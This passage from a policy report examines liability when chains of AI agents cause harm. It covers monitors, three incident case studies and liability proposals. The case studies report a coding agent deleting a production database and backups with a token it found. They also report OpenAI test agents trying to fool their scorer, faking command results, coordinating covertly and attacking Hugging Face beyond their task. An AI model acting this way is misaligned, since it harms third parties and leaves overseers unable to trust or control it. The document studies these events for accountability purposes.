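The pharmacy can't test a medicine label on a copy of the patient, but it could have a different model translate each label back into the language of the prescription, compare the translation with the prescription, and send any mismatch to the pharmacist. The pharmacy holds both documents, so it wouldn't need the vendors' cooperation. But different models often make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a test of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

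A monitor for the whole chain would need much more cooperation, because the firms would have to link their records and let the monitor read them, even though these contain trade secrets and private data. Banks have partly solved a similar problem. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Sharing patterns is better suited to problems that recur across many cases than to a single error such as a missing word.

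The firms would also have to agree in advance that their agents will obey the monitor's stop signal and will delay irreversible steps until the monitor has checked them. Someone other than the vendors should choose and pay for the monitor, just as polluting plants should not choose their own auditors. Developers would have to keep agents' messages readable. Training an agent to score well with a monitor can teach it to hide what the monitor looks for, so Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the monitor's results out of training.

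People would still have to handle the cases that the monitor cannot decide. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A pharmacist who sees only a few flagged labels has more time for each one but gets less practice, so Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some ordinary decisions for people. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends measuring how long a person takes to respond to an alert and take proper control, and what the agent does in the meantime. The pharmacy can hold a flagged label until the pharmacist is free, but a chain that makes payments or places orders needs an agreed rule for what its agents may do while they wait.

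## Three incidents traced from harm to answerable party

Three recent incidents give some idea of how hard it is to find who should answer for an agent. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a small company's data. In August 2025, thieves used an AI chat agent's access to copy data from hundreds of its customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test. For each, we can ask who was in the chain, what went wrong and at which link, who held the records, who could have stopped the harm, and who has paid or been sued. Every agent in the July break-in belonged to OpenAI, so that case also tests whether tracing is hard when the agents have a single owner.

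### PocketOS: one agent and four companies

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a coding agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the service for testing. Within nine seconds, it deleted the live database and the backups stored with it. Cursor supplied the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a hosting company, ran the servers that held the data.

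The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* explains that the agent found a mismatch in login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It used a token it had come across, and PocketOS had not realised the token allowed such deletions. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, blamed Cursor's agent, Railway's interface and an industry that he thinks advertises safety faster than it delivers it. The Freedom of the Press Foundation puts part of the blame on PocketOS for giving the agent access to its live system.

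These accounts differ on a point that could decide who should pay. PocketOS took on much of the risk if it knowingly let the agent into the live system. But Railway may also have issued a token with more power than a reasonable customer would expect, which would make it more responsible, and both explanations could be partly true.

Any of the four companies might have prevented the loss. PocketOS could have kept a backup with another supplier. Railway could have delayed the deletion or stored the backups separately from the data. Cursor could have required a person's approval, although most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command. Anthropic could have trained its model to stop and ask before deleting something it had not created.

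Cursor's software should have a record of what the agent read and did, and Railway's logs should include the command. But the public account relies on Crane's post and partly on the explanation the agent wrote when Crane asked why it had deleted the data. The Verge recommends treating such details with caution. Because the agent wrote its explanation after the event, it may be plausible without giving the actual cause.

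The car rental companies had the least control over any of this, and some could not operate without the service. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports more than 30 hours of disruption. Crane's post drew 4.5 million views. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, then joined the discussion and helped restore the data within an hour, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS had thought the data was gone, and it might have been back in business much sooner if it had reached the right person on the first day. A customer whose complaint gets less attention may have to wait longer.

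It is unclear whether anyone compensated the car rental companies. If PocketOS's suppliers capped damages at a year's fees, as software contracts often do, PocketOS could recover little by suing them.

### Salesloft Drift: one supplier and more than 700 customers

Drift is an AI chat agent that businesses use in sales. Salesloft, which sells sales software, bought it in 2024, so businesses that had already chosen Drift got a new supplier they hadn't chosen. Customers connected Drift to other services, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Each connection depended on a token that gave Drift access to the customer's data.

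According to McDermott Will & Emery's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens. From 8 to 18 August they used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts, and also got into a small number of Google Workspace email accounts. The intruders needed only the access that customers had given the chat agent, so the agent did not have to malfunction.

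Google's security researchers knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected, The Hacker News (2025) reported. Later accounts often omit "might". SOCRadar's *Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025), for example, counts more than 700 organisations as affected, including well-known technology and security companies. Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers", according to CPO Magazine. The two descriptions do not necessarily conflict, since a few hundred companies may be a small share of Salesforce's customers.

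Most of the stolen data was business contact information, such as names, email addresses, phone numbers and job titles, according to ThaiCERT's *Data Leak in Salesloft Drift Traced to GitHub Breach*. The people in these records may never have heard of Salesloft. The thieves also searched the data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services, according to *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*. A customer could therefore lose control of systems it had never connected to Drift.

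The suppliers mostly addressed responsibility by saying whether their own systems had been compromised. Google said that nobody had compromised Google Workspace or Alphabet, Google's parent company. Salesforce maintained that its core platform was not vulnerable, according to Particle.news' *Google Says Salesloft Drift Breach Reached Beyond Salesforce to Other Integrations*. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, concluded that the intruders had explored Salesloft's core systems but not breached them. These statements are of little help to a customer that wants to know who will pay for its losses, even if they are all accurate.

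Salesloft was in the best position to prevent the theft, because the intruders took the tokens from its platform. It would have had time to replace the tokens if it had known, since more than five weeks passed between the end of June and their first use in August. Customers could have limited what Drift was allowed to read, but they could not see into Salesloft's development platform, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon. Once the theft came to light, Salesforce, Salesloft and Google each protected many customers at once by cancelling Drift's tokens.

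The intruders deleted records of their searches to hide their activity, but Salesforce's logs survived, according to SecureWorld's *Salesloft Drift Breach Exposes Salesforce Data at Top Cyber Companies*. Salesforce therefore held the best evidence, though it was neither the source of the breach nor the owner of the data.

Customers had to do much of the clean-up themselves. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce Integrations* advised them to review every Drift connection, replace its credentials and keep checking for updated guidance. Google advised every organisation that had connected Drift to another service to assume its tokens had been stolen, so even customers that had lost nothing had to pay for checks. Whether a customer could recover this cost from Salesloft would depend largely on its contract.

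### Hugging Face: about 1,200 agents and one owner

Hugging Face is an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

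About 1,200 agents discovered they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of its exercises are impossible to solve in the required way. Agents given impossible exercises looked for a way to fool the program that scored them, and attacked Hugging Face in the hope of finding clues. They recognised that the attack was outside their task. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to fool.

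The agents also built their own delegation chain. One became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments when it was active. The agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had received work that led back to this coordinator. No person had set up these handoffs or planned them for the test.

Several things had to go wrong at OpenAI. The shared store let agents see one another's activity. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol to measure what the model could do. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI's monitoring also failed to alert anyone in time. OpenAI was responsible for the store, the filters and the monitoring, so a claimant did not have to establish which mattered most. If separate companies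 had supplied them, each could have blamed the others.

However, Hugging Face did not find out quickly who was attacking it, even though there was only one owner to identify. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that someone had already alerted the FBI by the time OpenAI noticed. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

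Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The agents had also taken over computing space that another company was renting from the cloud provider Modal, and used it to reach the internet. The company renting the space had no part in the test or in Hugging Face's business. It is unclear whether OpenAI has compensated that company or Hugging Face.

### What outside investigators could establish

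OpenAI had nearly all the records and shared far more of them than companies usually do, including the agents' raw reasoning. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. At first they had about 285 transcripts. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided more, bringing the total to about 1,300. They estimate that these covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

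Even these records had defects. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's work. They gave approximate start and end times, but the investigators had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false command results that an agent had substituted for the real ones. All the alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests meant to deceive the scoring program rather than human readers, but more skilful alterations would have been harder to find.

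Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free but few injured parties could afford.

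OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no fee. They did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and they acknowledge that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

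The investigation reveals much more about the agents than about the company. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave out whether the company's safeguards were effective, how far the agents had compromised its systems, and whether its planned remedies would work. They also left out earlier incidents in training. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards by May, and that one had gained administrator access to the shared store on 26 June. A court would want to know who at OpenAI knew about this before the attack. Just before OpenAI agreed to the investigation, METR had called for broader ones that would also trace such behaviour to its causes, such as particular training runs. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports.

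### California v. OpenAI

State officials soon began asking these questions. On 4 August, several state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published. Alabama followed with a subpoena, which its Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). On 16 November, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC under its laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

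The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper supervision. It rejects the idea that "rogue" AI caused the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored or missed signs of trouble in the preceding weeks. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

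In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling the company out for a problem every major AI developer has identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar message boards among other companies' agents, which gives his first point some support. But if the problem was well known, that also supports California's argument that OpenAI should have expected it.

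Much of the dispute concerns records. OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and a few dozen redacted messages, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI opened its files to investigators it had invited, on terms it had agreed to, but the state claims that it resisted the state's own investigators.

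California wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If a judge counted 80 incidents once for each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. If the judge instead counted a million misled users the same way, the total would be $5 billion.

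None of these remedies is designed to compensate Hugging Face. Penalties go to public funds, and an order to return money covers only what OpenAI gained from others. Hugging Face would probably need its own claim or a settlement to recover what it spent dealing with the attack.

### Comparing the three cases

| | PocketOS | Salesloft Drift | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of agents | One agent deleted the data | Thieves used an agent's access | About 700 agents attacked |
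| First to bear the loss | PocketOS and the car rental companies | Drift's customers and the people in their records | Hugging Face and some of its users |
| What limited the loss | Railway restored the data | Salesforce, Google and Salesloft cancelled tokens | Hugging Face stopped the attack |
| Important unknown | What access PocketOS had knowingly given the agent | How many of the 700 organisations lost data | What OpenAI's staff knew beforehand |

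Having more owners did not always make the cause harder to find. The Drift data theft involved hundreds of companies, yet by 8 September 2025, three weeks after it ended, Salesloft had traced the stolen tokens to its own development platform. The detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack took more than six weeks and still left important questions unanswered. The Drift theft also had a simpler cause, though, and Salesforce had kept usable logs. The number of owners had more effect on who would answer for the loss. California could sue OpenAI without deciding which of its teams had made the decisive mistake, while a car rental company would have to choose between PocketOS and three suppliers with which it probably had no contract.

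In all three cases, the early help came from companies acting voluntarily or protecting their own systems, before any court was involved. It worked quickly, but it depended on publicity in the PocketOS case and on OpenAI's consent in the METR investigation. Companies rarely publish their contract terms or settlements, so they may have settled more of the losses under contract than is publicly known.

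Three well-known cases cannot show how often such failures happen. They became known because a founder wrote a widely read post, hundreds of companies had to warn their customers, and the victim of an attack was itself an AI company. A patient with a wrong medicine label might never learn that an agent had written it. If California's figures are right, even a count of all published incidents would have missed about two-thirds of the times that OpenAI alone lost control of its agents. The three cases are also a poor guide to how chains of contracting agents would fail, because none involved one company's agent hiring another's.

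## Proposals for keeping one party answerable

After the attack on Hugging Face, California had a single company to sue. A patient injured by the combined work of a pharmacy and two vendors does not, unless a rule or a contract makes one party answerable. Some recent proposals would decide in advance who pays the patient. Others would mainly produce better evidence about who made the mistake, which would help the companies divide the loss afterwards.

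### Accept the liability, or stop and ask

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, three researchers at Google DeepMind propose "liability firebreaks", points in a chain of delegation where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or halt and ask the person who wanted the work done for fresh authority. Because an agent is not a legal person, its owner would have to agree in advance to take on any liability it accepts.

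Suppose vendor A's agent wants to send a hard-to-read prescription to a fourth firm that specialises in handwriting. If vendor A's contract contains a firebreak, either vendor A answers to the pharmacy for the fourth firm's mistakes, or its agent stops and the pharmacy decides whether to allow the extra supplier. Vendor A could still claim from the fourth firm under their own contract, but the pharmacy would not have to find that firm or prove what it did.

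Vendor A has only $50,000 in assets, so it could accept liability for a $1 million injury without risking more than it already does. It would have a strong reason to accept if stopping to ask lost it business.

The problem with stopping to ask is the time it takes. If each of the 200 labels in a batch triggers a request that takes a minute to consider, the pharmacy's manager needs more than three hours. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that confirming every action can remove the benefit of delegating. The manager could instead approve each new supplier once, but that approval would cover labels nobody has seen yet. The Google DeepMind researchers want stricter firebreaks for actions that nobody can undo. The pharmacy can correct a label until the patient takes the medicine home, so the best place for a compulsory stop is just before the pharmacist hands it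 over.

A firebreak is also a contract term, and it protects the user who gave the instruction. The patient gave no instruction and has no contract with vendor A, so a firebreak would help the patient directly only if a law gave outsiders the same claim as the user.

### One company pays first

Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose a rule for dividing losses when agents from several developers combine without a person selecting them. Srinivasan lists three options without choosing between them: proportional fault, joint and several liability, and a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent is primarily responsible.

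Suppose the patient's loss is 100, and a court assigns 50% of the fault to the pharmacy, 30% to vendor A and 20% to vendor B. The pharmacy built its own orchestrating agent, so it is both developer and deployer. Vendor A is insolvent and pays nothing.

| Rule | Patient receives | Pharmacy bears | Vendor B bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional fault | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Joint and several, patient claims from the pharmacy | 100 | 80 | 20 |
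| Joint and several, patient claims from vendor B | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Joint and several, solvent firms split vendor A's share by fault | 100 | 71.4 | 28.6 |
| Presumption against the pharmacy | 100 | 80 | 20 |

The patient bears vendor A's missing 30 under proportional fault, and the solvent firms bear it under the other rules. In the second and third rows, the firm the patient claims from can recover the other solvent firm's share but not vendor A's. Vendor B could therefore bear half the loss for a fifth of the fault if the patient claims from it first. Splitting the missing share between the solvent firms by fault avoids this. The pharmacy then bears 100 × 50/70, or about 71, and vendor B bears 100 × 20/70, or about 29.

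The presumption gives the same figures as a claim against the pharmacy under joint and several liability, but the patient does not first have to prove that the pharmacy is liable. The pharmacy is presumed responsible and has to trace the error to recover money from its vendors. It therefore has a reason to keep records and to avoid vendors that cannot pay.

If the pharmacy could rebut the patient's case by showing that vendor A dropped "weekly", the patient would be left with a claim against a company that has no money. To protect the patient, the law would have to treat evidence about vendor A as relevant only to the pharmacy's recourse. The pharmacy could still defend itself by showing that the label was correct or did not cause the injury.

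If the pharmacy had bought its orchestrating agent from a software company, Srinivasan's presumption would fall on that company. This makes sense if the company designed the request form that had no field for frequency. But the patient may never have heard of the company, and the company may not know which vendors the pharmacy's agent hires. A presumption against the deployer, in this case the pharmacy, would give the patient a defendant they already know, and the pharmacy could then seek compensation from the software company.

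Either version has a loophole, because a business could make a subsidiary with almost no assets the party that pays first. Closing it requires some assurance that that party can pay.

### Insurance, bonds and escrow

A law could require every company that offers an agent for hire to carry liability insurance, and let an injured person claim directly from the insurer, as many countries do for road accidents. The pharmacy's agent could check a vendor's cover when it reads the vendor's agent card. Some insurance of this kind already exists. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) cites the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which combines a certification standard for agents with audits and liability cover.

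A bond is money that the supplier sets aside before starting work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a version in which the supplier places this stake in escrow, where neither side can touch it. The work counts as successful unless the customer objects within an agreed period and puts up a matching stake. If automatic checks cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money.

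This design suits faults that the customer notices quickly, such as a label in the wrong language. If the patient's injury comes to light after three months, vendor A will probably have its stake back, and the only penalty left will be a lower reputation score. The escrow would also pay the pharmacy rather than the patient.

A bond big enough to cover the injury would be expensive. If vendor A had to lock up $1 million that could otherwise earn 5%, the bond would cost it $50,000 a year, even though a 1% yearly risk of the injury makes the expected harm only $10,000. Insurance is cheaper because one pool of money can cover many vendors whose accidents happen at different times. With 500 vendors like A, an insurer would expect about five claims a year, totaling $5 million.

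This calculation may not hold if vendors share a model. If 100 of those vendors rent the same model, and an update makes it drop the same word for all of them, the insurer could face $100 million in claims at once. It would have to hold more capital, charge more, or limit how many vendors it covers on any one model. Such a limit would give vendors a reason to use different models, which might also reduce the number of patients one fault can affect.

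### Certified subcontractors

Another approach is to stop unreliable agents from getting the work. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes basing an agent's permissions on three tests: whether it keeps to its constraints, whether it resists made-up facts, and how it behaves under pressure in an ethical dilemma. Its lowest result sets its tier, so a high score on one test cannot make up for a low score on another. The lowest tier allows small, pre-approved tasks. The highest permission lets an agent change itself, and the second-highest lets it delegate to other agents.

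An agent may delegate a task only to an agent that has itself reached the tier the task requires. The delegating agent is liable for any breach, and its audit record shows which agent it chose. If translating labels required tier 3 and vendor B's agent had reached only tier 2, the pharmacy's agent could not send it the job, even if the pharmacy's agent had reached tier 3 or higher.

Baxi also lowers each certificate's score over time, multiplying it by e^(−λt), where t is the time since the last full test and λ sets the rate of decline. With a score of 0.90, a threshold of 0.80 and a λ of 0.02 per month, an agent would drop below the threshold after about six months. The agent could be demoted sooner after a random test. Any change to the model cancels the certificate, so a vendor that rents its model could lose its permission to work when the developer updates the model.

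The design rates a chain by its weakest agent, so it misses errors that build up along the chain. If three agents each do their part correctly 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three get it right only about 86% of the time. Yet the chain gets the same tier as one of these agents alone. A certificate also doesn't cover the request that an agent will receive. Vendor A's agent could pass every test and still leave out "weekly" because the pharmacy's form had no place for it.

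Baxi proves that the system limits how much an agent can owe, but the limit applies only to the penalties written into its contracts. A label contract with a $100 penalty uses up $100 of the limit, even if a wrong label could cost a patient $1 million. The system also accepts only tasks whose results a program can verify. A program can check whether a prescription reading includes a frequency, but it cannot fully check a translation.

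### Clearing each piece of work

Banks and exchanges use clearing houses to work out what each side owes before money changes hands. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, of the company Evolutionairy AI, propose something similar for agents. The two sides sign a description of the work, the evidence that will count, and the conditions for payment. The agent does the work and submits its evidence, several checkers examine it, and the system issues an instruction to pay, withhold or refund. Riskier jobs get more checkers, longer delays and larger deposits.

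The most useful part of the design is that a checker gets no vote if it relied on evidence weaker than a minimum the parties agreed on. The design ranks evidence in six classes, from an agent's own report (the weakest) to a mathematical proof (the strongest). In an invented example, a coding agent fixes a fault for $1,500 but adds an outside software package that the contract forbids, then reports no problems. An AI judge approves the work, but its vote does not count because it relied on the agent's own report. A human reviewer also misses the package, but an automatic rule detects it. The client pays $1,300 and keeps $200 towards removing the package, while the agent's $500 deposit stays locked during a 24-hour appeal period.

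When an agent subcontracts, the system creates a new signed obligation linked to the one above it. A company's record then reflects its own work, its choice of subcontractors, and the terms it set for them. If vendor A picked a careless handwriting firm, vendor A's record would also get worse, and the vendor might have to post a larger deposit on its next job. Vendor A would therefore have a reason to choose carefully even when the patient never sues.

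In the pharmacy case, an obligation that required a frequency would have stopped vendor A's text before it reached vendor B, provided the pharmacy's agent waited for the result of the check. But the pharmacy's form did not require one. If the obligation copied the form, vendor A would have done exactly what it had promised, and the system would have paid it and improved its record. de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan acknowledge that they cannot guarantee against a badly written obligation or a checker that misreads good evidence. They do guarantee that the system makes no significant payment on evidence below the agreed minimum, but they acknowledge that this follows directly from how they define the system.

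The sums at stake are also too small to cover an injury. The fee for a label might be a dollar, so withholding it would not compensate the patient. RAILS determines what should happen to deposits but leaves other institutions to hold the money. The patient is also not one of the parties who signed.

### Compulsory identity and handoff records

At every handoff, Srinivasan would also require a record of which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. A verifiable identity standard would connect each agent to its developer. These records would show that vendor A lost the word "weekly", but not whether its text-recognition software or its agent was at fault, because they would not list the tools each agent used.

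The patient also needs to know which company was running the agent, and that may not be its developer. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) lists GLEIF, the foundation behind a global system of company identifiers, among the organisations working on this gap between identity and authority. If an agent carried its owner's company identifier, the patient would at least know whom to write to.

In the United States, the work is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft plan by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2026) asked the public how to identify agents, audit them, and prevent their owners from later denying what the agents did. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and planned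 a demonstration project. In October, NIST followed this with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the demonstration should lead to a practical guide for businesses that uses products already on sale. Such a guide could help the pharmacy control its own agent, but it would not require vendor A to keep a log.

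The American government has the same problem with its own agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) cites the intelligence official Doug Cossa as saying that federal agencies had no unified system for identifying AI agents.

Singapore has moved faster on guidance, launching a framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The May and June version is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator. It added case studies on systems with several agents and on agents from outside suppliers, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework advises organisations and does not decide who compensates an injured person, though a court might consult it when deciding what a careful company would have done.

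### Why cheaper tracing allows stricter liability

Better records can also change how strict the law should be. In Hoshino's model, firms split work too much when they pay for only part of the resulting harm, but enforcement costs more when the law makes them pay for a larger share.

The invented firm from the discussion of over-splitting shows how this works. Four handoffs were best for society, but the firm chose 8 − 4g if it had to pay a share g of the outside harm. The extra 4(1 − g) handoffs cost society 8(1 − g)² thousand dollars a year. Suppose investigators and courts cost c × g, where c is the cost of making the firm pay for all the outside harm. The sum of these two costs is lowest when 16(1 − g) = c, or g = 1 − c/16.

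| Cost of enforcing full liability (c) | Best share for the firm to pay | Handoffs the firm chooses | Loss from too many handoffs | Spending on enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | 50% | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 75% | 5 | 0.5 | 3 |

At a tracing cost of 16, it is better not to trace the harm at all. Each time the cost halves, the best share rises and the loss from too many handoffs falls to a quarter of its previous value, which matches Hoshino's general result. A legislator who wants strict liability could therefore start by making errors cheaper to trace.

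Keeping records also costs money. When c falls from 8 to 4, the loss and the enforcement spending together fall from 6 to 3.5. If the necessary records cost this firm more than the 2.5 saved, they are not worth keeping for this purpose alone. The example also does not apply where an extra handoff makes the result more accurate.

### What the proposals would cost

A small pharmacy may be unable to bear a $1 million loss while it tries to recover the money from its vendors, so a rule that makes it pay first could push it to join a chain or buy everything from one large supplier. Insurance reduces this problem, because a premium can depend on how much work a company does. Certification is harder on small firms because much of its cost is fixed. If testing costs $20,000 a year, a vendor with 500 customers spends $40 per customer, while one with ten spends $2,000. Baxi also warns that powerful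 participants could influence whoever sets the thresholds and use the thresholds to keep rivals out.

Strict rules could discourage the use of helpful specialists, but the effect depends on the type of rule. A duty to stop, log or certify at every handoff makes all handoffs more expensive, including those that make patients safer. Liability for harm mainly discourages the handoffs likely to cause it. A pharmacy that pays for injuries has a reason to hire a specialist translator that makes fewer mistakes than its own agent. This advantage shrinks if courts often blame the wrong company or if the pharmacy cannot tell which translator is better.

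Handoff records could also expose trade secrets and patients' data. To limit this, *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests that each company monitor its own subcontractor and pass a signed report up the chain. The pharmacy would then depend on vendor A to report honestly on a firm that vendor A chose, so an outside body would have to certify vendor A's monitoring. The paper also suggests using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation ran correctly without revealing the data. Such a proof could show that vendor A ran the agreed software on the prescription, but not that the software read the prescription correctly.

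These methods add delay and computing costs, and the Google DeepMind researchers worry that safety could become "a luxury good". They propose compulsory checks for certain kinds of work, such as handling health data, so that no company could skip them to lower its price. The pharmacy's competitors would then have to pay for the same check on frequencies. The researchers accept that for short, low-risk jobs, these methods may cost more than the job is worth.

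### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Who has to act | What happens after the wrong label | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firebreak | Each company that subcontracts | The company that accepted liability pays its customer | That company has no money, or people approve requests without thinking |
| Presumption | The orchestrator's developer or the deployer | One company pays the patient, then claims from the others | Easy rebuttals, or an empty company at the top |
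| Compulsory insurance | Vendors and insurers | The insurer pays, up to the limit of the policy | Exclusions, or one model fault that causes many claims |
| Bond or escrow | Vendors and their customers | The customer may receive the vendor's stake | The stake is too small or already returned |
| Certification | Testers and every company in the chain | The delegating company answers for the breach | Good agents combine badly, or the tests become a barrier to entry |
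| Clearing | Both sides of each contract, and neutral checkers | The system withholds payment and marks the vendor's record | The contract asked for the wrong thing |
| Identity and records | Every company in the chain | Investigators can see where the error began | Nobody has to pay |

For medicine labels, the pharmacy is the best candidate to pay first. It is already known to the patient, holds the prescription and both vendors' outputs, and decides when to release a label. Compulsory insurance would give the vendors the means to reimburse the pharmacy, and handoff records would help it claim against them. The pharmacy could check for a missing dosing frequency without a full clearing system.

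A rule that makes the deployer pay first would not protect someone whose personal agent hires two other agents to file a tax return, because the person harmed is also the deployer. A presumption against the developer of the orchestrating agent would help that person more, provided it covered financial losses.

Most of these designs are untested. Baxi offers proofs but no trial, and de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan use invented cases. The Accord in Bangladesh is better evidence that binding the buyer can make suppliers safer, but it dealt with factories that engineers could visit again. A pharmacy chain could run a more direct test by randomly assigning its vendors either their usual contracts or contracts with compulsory insurance and full recourse. It could then send every vendor invented prescriptions that don't say how often to take the drug, and count how many vendors ask about the omission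 before any label reaches a pharmacist.
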